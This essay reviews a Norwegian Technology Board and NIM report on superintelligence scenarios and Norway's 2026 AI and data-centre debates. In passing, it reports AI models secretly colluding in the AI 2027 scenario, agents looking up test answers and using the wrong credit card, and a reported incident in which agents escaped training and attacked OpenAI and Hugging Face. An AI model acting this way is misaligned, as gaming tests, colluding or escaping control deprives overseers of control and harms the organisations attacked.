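The scenarios assume superintelligence, so they are not evidence that it is coming. Teknologirådet and NIM discuss its likelihood in a separate chapter and describe the field as deeply divided and full of conflicting interests. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined estimate was a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at most tasks by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. By that estimate, the scenarios take place well before superintelligence becomes more likely than not.

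Among the alarmed views, the report presents *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that people would be unable to stop it. It also summarises *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In one, the United States and China put winning the race before safety, their AI models secretly work together, and humanity dies out. In the other, the two countries slow down and cooperate. The report's own global scenario has a very similar turning point.

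The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead see AI as a normal technology. They distinguish developing a technology from using it, and expect practical obstacles to make its spread slow and manageable. They argue that there is no empirical basis for limitless scaling or an intelligence explosion, and that talk of superintelligence distracts from present problems such as copyright, data security and the concentration of power. Teknologirådet and NIM support the sceptics with a study of more than 21,000 test runs, in which AI agents looked up test answers online and booked flights with the wrong credit card.

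The chapter presents both camps fairly, but none of the scenarios shows the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A fifth scenario, in which powerful AI spreads slowly and never becomes superintelligent, would have let readers compare the two views.

Teknologirådet and NIM themselves also call hype a strategic resource, which companies use to get funding and political influence and critics use to get their warnings across. They say it attracts political attention but also exaggerates how mature the technology is. Companies and critics plausibly both benefit from dramatic stories, but the two institutions offer no evidence of how large the effect is, and a claim can be true even if the person making it benefits. Whether the warnings are exaggerated depends on the question that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares.

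The 2025 report calls for society to keep control of advanced AI because losing control could do serious harm, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

### Three errors and some outdated figures

Three statements in the chapter on likelihood are wrong or have the wrong source.

- **The pause letter.** Teknologirådet and NIM describe the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4. They say it also called for making the risk of extinction a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That sentence is not in the letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It comes from a statement that the Center for AI Safety published two months later. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement but not the letter, so the mix-up hides who was asking for what.
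- **Grok 5.** The report gives Elon Musk's planned model about six million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Musk's figure was six trillion, a million times as many. Even GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion.
- **Amodei's estimate.** The report says that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, puts the probability of AI causing humanity's downfall at 10 to 25 percent, and cites the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is mainly about the good that AI could do and contains no such estimate. Amodei gave the range in a 2023 podcast interview, and it covered catastrophes for civilisation more broadly. The essay does say that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but it adds that it could take much longer, which the report leaves out.

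None of this changes the human rights analysis. But politicians may well quote these pages, and a technology board should have questioned the parameter count in particular.

The report's capability figures have aged quickly. Citing METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Teknologirådet and NIM wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks that take a person about an hour, and that this length had doubled roughly every seven months. The report does not mention that METR measures the length of task a model completes half the time. The one-hour figure was already out of date in December 2025, since METR had put GPT-5 at over two hours that August. By late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress has at least kept up with the trend, since doubling every seven months from one hour would give about nine hours by then.

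### The Norwegian debate in 2026

The report does not seem to have drawn much public comment when it came out. Nine months later, in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, warned on X about the speed of AI development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) ("AI warnings have made Støre phone abroad") reported Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre's response on loss of control over AI. Støre said that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, the authorities would have stepped in.

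That month Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, described a world much like the company scenario. According to TU.no's *FNs menneskerettssjef advarer* ("UN human rights chief warns"), he said that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI and that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

On 21 September, Støre, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and 20 other leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They call for mandatory testing of models before release, evaluation by independent experts and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would be a milder version of the World AI Control Panel.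 But neither the United States nor China signed the appeal, and in the report's scenario they agreed to negotiate only after losing control of their own systems.

Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* ("Harsh criticism of Støre's AI appeal"), reported for the broadcaster NRK that Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said the appeal had no real power. Goodwin was still positive about Norway taking the initiative, according to Urke. Another obstacle, according to Kabashi (2026) in *Kontrollen over KI handler om statssikkerhet* ("Control over AI is about state security"), is that the great powers recognise many of the same risks but mean very different things by human control.

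The dispute about hype resurfaced in the trade paper Computerworld, where Stenseng (2026), in *KI-agenter* ("AI agents"), asked whether the companies' talk of doom was a diversion. The editor noted that they had invested enormous sums and earned little so far, and that the warnings drew attention away from lawsuits over their training data. But Stenseng also took the danger seriously, and did not believe that OpenAI had staged an incident in the summer of 2026, when its agents got out of their training environment, found a way to communicate and attacked both OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The companies had an interest in the story even though the incident was real, so accusing them of hype does little to settle how serious the danger is.

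Others wanted action. An unsigned opinion piece, Digi.no's *Norge bør ta initiativ til å stoppe ondsinnet KI* (2026) ("Norway should take the initiative to stop malicious AI"), argued that even the technology companies' leaders now had to admit they were not in control. In November, Wold (2026) wrote in *Trygg KI* ("Safe AI") that a leading AI company had itself reported that AI was speeding up its own development enough to cross the company's safety threshold, and concluded that nobody could count on development slowing down by itself. The reported speed-up is far from an intelligence explosion, but it makes the assumption of one look less far-fetched than it did in December 2025.

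### The government's new strategy and expert group

In October 2026, Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt* ("Norway's AI strategy is from 2020. Now it is to be rewritten") that the government would replace the country's 2020 AI strategy. The new strategy is also to cover AI safety. The government met with experts and others in the field to gather suggestions, which it also wanted to use to follow up the appeal, according to Urke.

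On 13 November the digitalisation ministry appointed a fast-working expert group. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026) ("To assess the consequences of AI for fundamental security interests") links the group's task to the new opportunities and threats that the technology brings. Olav Lysne, a professor at OsloMet and director of the research centre SimulaMet, leads the group. He has previously led state committees on digital vulnerability and on national control of infrastructure. The group has eight members, according to Teige's *Norway Weighs AI Threats* (2026).

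The group met for the first time the same day and has until 1 March 2027 to give its advice. Jørgenrud (2026) wrote in *Skal forberede Norge på KI-trusler* ("To prepare Norway for AI threats") that the government is taking even the most extreme scenarios seriously, from biological weapons to AI that gets completely out of control. The ministry told Jørgenrud (2026) that it would use the advice in the new AI strategy and a revised national security strategy, both due in the first half of 2027 (*Lysne får hasteoppdrag om KI-trusler*, "Lysne gets urgent assignment on AI threats").

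There is no sign that the Board's report prompted any of this. Urke traced the appeal to warnings from company heads, developers and researchers. The expert group also starts from national security, while the Board and NIM started from people's rights. The report's state scenario may be the part most relevant to Lysne's group, because it describes how a government that fears outside threats can let security override those rights.

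## The 2026 dispute over data centres and whether to close the Board

The Board's other strategic priority, technology within the limits of nature, led to a much fiercer argument than superintelligence did. In September 2025 the Board brought together an expert group on data centres, which house the servers that store data and run AI models. On its project page, *Data Centres in Norway*, the Board promised a report with policy recommendations by the summer of 2026. *Data Centres in Norway – Assessing the Societal Benefits* (*Datasentre i Norge – vurderinger av samfunnsnytte*) came out in early October, and three weeks later a PR consultant argued that Norway should close the Board.

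The group's six members included professors of energy law, electric power and economics, and a manager from Sigma2, which runs Norway's national supercomputers. The Board's chair, Sverre Gotaas, was also a member.

### How data centres get their power

Norway attracts data centre companies with its cheap renewable power, cold climate and good networks, but they need a grid connection before they can build. In *Norge trenger teknologiråd* ("Norway needs a technology board"), the Board's director explains that access to the grid depends on how mature a project is (Tennøe, 2026). This favours data centres because their owners have capital and can build quickly. Priority does not depend on what the power is for, so data that society depends on has the same place in the queue as commercial entertainment, as Bredin and Løndal (2026) write for NRK in *Ny rapport* ("New report").

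The capacity connected to data centres grew from 135 megawatts in 2019 to 964 in 2026, and another 4,220 megawatts are reserved towards 2035. Tennøe says data centres account for over 50 percent of all capacity reserved with Statnett, the state-owned grid operator. In the draft that NRK reported on, the share was 47 percent, and data centres also made up more than half of the queue for capacity not yet reserved. A year earlier, the Board put their share of reserved capacity at 40 percent.

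Foreign companies own 90.6 percent of data centre capacity. NRK first reported this as nine out of ten data centres and had to correct it, because the figure measures power and a few large sites can account for most of the total. A separate analysis for the government by the consultancy Menon Economics linked 94 percent of the industry's value added in 2025 to foreign owners, according to Digi.no's *Rapport* (2026) ("Report").

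The expert group assessed four kinds of societal benefit:

- **Value creation**, both local and national, including lasting jobs and how much of the value stays in Norway.
- **Contribution to the energy system**, through surplus heat that others can use and through reserve power.
- **Use of land and water.**
- **Strategic capacity and digital sovereignty**, meaning whether Norway has control over computing that it depends on.

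The Board's strongest criticism of data centres concerns value creation. Thousands of people work on building a data centre, but very few are needed to run it. *Teknologirådets rapport gir ikke grunnlag for datasenterstopp* ("The Board's report gives no grounds for a data centre halt") (Haraldsen, 2026) describes how the Board distinguishes between the owner of the building, the firms that help operate it and the companies that sell services running on the servers. The last group creates most of the value, and Tennøe says the income from these services goes mainly to the technology giants. Sovereignty is a related problem, because a data centre in Norway may not be under Norwegian control if its owner is subject to American law.

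The four headings are sensible, but nobody can use them to rank projects until someone decides how much each one counts. A foreign-owned AI centre that heats a town might do well on energy and badly on sovereignty, while a Norwegian one that stores health records and wastes its heat would do the opposite. The Board left the weighting for a later proposal.

### How much of the demand is AI

AI accounts for much of the data centre industry's expected growth but a smaller part of its current power use. *Arbeidsoppgaver i datasenternæringen* (2026) ("Work tasks in the data centre industry"), a fact sheet from the labour research institute Fafo, attributes the industry's growth largely to AI. But four cryptocurrency miners used about 40 percent of all data centre power in 2025, according to findings by the communications authority Nkom that Sævold (2026) reported in *Nkom-rapport* ("Nkom report").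 The remaining 60 percent or so covered AI along with cloud storage, e-mail and everything else that runs on servers.

Most of the new computing power would probably serve customers abroad. *Norge setter av 10 ganger mer kraft til datasentre enn vi trenger* ("Norway sets aside 10 times more power for data centres than we need") (Finholt, 2026) estimates how much power it would take for all of Norwegian working life to use AI. The estimate is one developer's own calculation, but it suggests that Norway's own need for AI cannot justify most of the power reservations. Exporting computing is no worse in principle than exporting aluminium. In 2024 the Board itself had asked for more supercomputers in Norway, so it was not against computing as such.

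Reserved capacity also overstates how much power data centres will use. If all the connected and reserved capacity ran around the clock, it would use about 45 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, roughly a third of Norway's normal hydropower production. Actual use was 3.14 TWh in 2025, nearly four times the 2022 level, according to metered data in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Datasentrenes strømforbruk er nesten firedoblet på tre år* ("Data centres' power use has nearly quadrupled in three years"). In August 2026 the centres used only half as much power as they would have if they had all peaked at once. Growth slowed to 7.8 percent in the first eight months of 2026. Even when a centre uses little power, its reservation keeps others from getting the capacity.

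### A summary without its figures

The Board shared a summary of its report about a week before the full report was available, and NRK ran the story on 29 September. The next day, the trade association Norsk Datasenterindustri objected that the full figures were missing, as Resvoll (2026) reported in *Datasenterindustrien slakter Teknologirådet* ("The data centre industry slams the Board"). Haraldsen, who defends the report, also thinks the debate started on a poor basis. Politicians were calling for an immediate halt to new data centres, which the report did not recommend, before anyone could check the evidence.

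This is a fair criticism, because the report was already late and another week would have made little difference.

Criticism continued after the report's publication. Øystein Eriksen Søreide, head of the technology employers' association Abelia, called it a "scare report" in Wilhelmsen and Andreassen (2026), *Abelia og Norsk Datasenterindustri kritiserer Teknologirådet* ("Abelia and Norsk Datasenterindustri criticise the Board"). He found much of it professionally useful but objected to the claim that data centres could in theory use over half of Norway's hydropower in 2036. The energy directorate, NVE, expects data centres to use 8 TWh in 2030, while power-intensive industry uses more than 35 TWh today.

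The claim presumably counts projects still in the queue, since connected and reserved capacity together would not reach half. It is therefore an upper limit and a poor forecast. The Board replied that NVE's forecasts had been too low. In 2024 NVE did not expect data centres to reach 4 TWh before 2030, but by its figures they used 3.3 TWh in 2025. To reach 8 TWh in 2030, use would have to grow by about 19 percent a year, much faster than it grew in early 2026.

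Traditional industry sided with the Board. Herøya Industriforening, an industry association at Herøya, wanted stricter state regulation, as did the left-wing Red Party. The Conservative mayor of Skien, where Google is building a huge data centre, instead spoke of jobs and new industry.

### The call to close the Board

Stein Jacob Frisch (2026) argued for closing the Board on 26 October in *Teknologirådet bør legges ned* ("The Board should be closed"). Frisch argued that the Board had used old figures, ignored suppliers and subsidised power, and treated foreign ownership as a problem although foreign money had built Norwegian industry. Frisch also said the Board had been wrong about hydrogen and batteries, and wanted elected politicians to stop listening to it even before it closed.

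Tennøe replied four days later and began with Frisch's interests. Frisch had said that he had worked closely with data centre companies for eight years, but not that he is a partner in the PR firm Frisch AS. Readers should know about both, but neither affects whether the figures are right. The Board has a similar problem, which Frisch did not raise. Its chair runs an industrial park whose companies also need power, and took part in assessing a competitor for that power.

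### Value added per megawatt-hour

The main factual dispute concerns a Statistics Norway comparison of value added per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity used. Value added is what a business earns beyond the cost of the goods and services it buys, and it pays for wages, capital and profits.

The report relied on figures for 2023, when power-intensive industry was far ahead of data centres. Statistics Norway published the 2024 figures about two weeks after the report came out. Frisch wrote that value added from data centres had risen by 41 percent and was now just below that of power-intensive industry, which in Frisch's view removed the whole basis for the Board's main conclusion. Tennøe replied that the lead had shrunk but that other industry was still ahead.

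Neither gave the amounts in kroner, but the percentages allow a rough comparison. If the 41 percent is the rise in data centres' value added per MWh from 2023 to 2024, and industry's figure did not change, data centres produced about 70 percent as much value per MWh as industry in 2023 and almost as much in 2024.

Frisch's wording could also mean that *total* value added rose by 41 percent. The data centres' electricity use rose by 45 percent that year, so their value added per MWh would then have fallen by about 3 percent. In that case, the gap could have narrowed only because industry did worse, which would be a much weaker argument for data centres.

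On either reading, Tennøe is right that industry was still ahead, and Frisch is right that the Board's claim of considerably lower value creation was out of date almost immediately. But the 2024 figures don't affect the Board's argument about the grid, because maturity would be a poor way to choose between projects even if data centres and aluminium plants created the same value per MWh.

An average for all data centres is also of limited use for choosing between them. Steen, Oppegaard and Thorbjørnsen (2026) explain in *Datasenternæringen i Norge* ("The data centre industry in Norway") that the category ranges from a small shared server room to a technology giant's largest facilities. It also includes the cryptocurrency miners. If the miners create less value per MWh than other data centres, those other data centres may already create more value per MWh than power-intensive industry.

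### Suppliers, subsidies and foreign capital

Frisch says that traditional industry survives on subsidised power and pays very little electricity tax, a point Tennøe did not answer. Cheap power lowers a company's costs and so raises its measured value added. The gap in 2024 was small enough that correcting for this might put data centres ahead.

Tennøe only partly answered Frisch's point about suppliers. Frisch cited estimates that suppliers account for about 88 percent of jobs in oil and gas and 77 percent in traditional power-intensive industry. Data centres must replace servers every three to five years and rebuild their cooling and power systems, so Frisch expects their suppliers to keep growing. Tennøe listed the number and type of lasting jobs among the things to consider, but did not discuss equipment replacement.

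The Board found that few of the jobs that data centres bring are likely to be in programming or AI, according to Resvoll. In August, before the Board's report, SINTEF and the university NTNU also found that data centres created less local value than power-intensive industry, Resvoll (2026) wrote in *Rapport* ("Report"). Both institutions had a member in the Board's expert group.

Tennøe had a good answer to Frisch on foreign capital. Frisch pointed out that foreigners provided 92 percent of the investment when Norsk Hydro started in 1905 and that American money financed the oil industry, and added that data centre founders had tried hard to find Norwegian investors. Tennøe accepted the history but said that Frisch had left out the conditions Norway had set. When foreign companies bought up Norwegian waterfalls, the Storting responded after 1905 with an emergency "panic law" and then with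 concession laws that required a licence. It also introduced a right of reversion, which let the state take over the waterfall and power plant when the licence ran out. Oil companies later had to accept Norwegian participation, transfer expertise and use Norwegian suppliers.

The comparison has a weakness, since a planned data centre, unlike a waterfall, can go to Sweden instead. Tennøe answered that other countries are also tightening their rules. Denmark has temporarily stopped all new grid connections, Finland has removed tax advantages for data centres, and Ireland requires new ones to bring their own power generation. Companies turned away there may look to Norway, which gives Norway more room to set conditions.

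### Hydrogen and batteries

Tennøe did not respond to the criticism of the Board's earlier forecasts. Frisch had written that in 2021 the Board saw good conditions for a large Norwegian hydrogen industry, and that in 2022 it called batteries one of the country's most promising green opportunities. Both industries have since disappointed. Equinor gave up its plan to pipe hydrogen to Germany, and the battery company Freyr abandoned its factory in Mo i Rana.

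Frisch has a point, especially on batteries. In the title of its 2022 publication, the Board said they could become Norway's most valuable green venture. By the Board's description, the hydrogen brief is more balanced and covers both opportunities and challenges. But two examples from more than 20 years of reports are little evidence of how often the Board is right, and Frisch did not compare it with other forecasters at the time.

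The examples also fit badly with the claim that the Board would have opposed Norsk Hydro in 1905, since a board that was too enthusiastic about hydrogen and batteries does not dislike new industry in general. They would be better evidence that the Board misjudges which industries will succeed, which is a reason to check its forecasts more carefully but not enough reason to close it.

### What politicians asked for and what is missing

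The Norwegian Government had already made jobs and local value creation a goal in *An industry that contributes to value creation and jobs*, part of its 2025 data centre strategy, before the Board raised the question of societal benefit. Tennøe notes that in March 2026 a majority in the Storting asked the government to assess the societal benefit of new data centres. The request may have come from a proposal by Socialist Left members for a national licensing system, which a committee considered in Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S*. The members wanted criteria for societal benefit, use of waste heat, and openness about who owns the centres and who their customers are.

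Unions had also asked for more. The engineers' union NITO called for a data centre policy on Norway's terms in *It is urgent to have a data center policy on our terms* (Lein and Sund, 2025). The following month, in *Data centres must be included in the Norwegian tripartite model*, Lein (2026) criticised the government's strategy for not mentioning collective agreements or cooperation between unions, employers and the state. None of the Board's four headings directly covers these issues.

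The minister Torgeir Micaelsen told NRK that the government wanted controlled growth and better regulation, and that data centres should serve Norwegian interests. Øivind A. Nilsen, the economist in the expert group, said in NHH's *Foreign companies dominate data centre capacity* (2026) that the task was to ask which data centres benefit Norway.

The Board has not yet shown how to turn that question into a rule. Tennøe promised that the expert group would propose, before the end of 2026, a way to prioritise grid access. The Board's English publication list did not include a proposal on 27 November. The group will have to recommend how much weight each kind of benefit should get, and who should decide when a project does well on one and badly on another.
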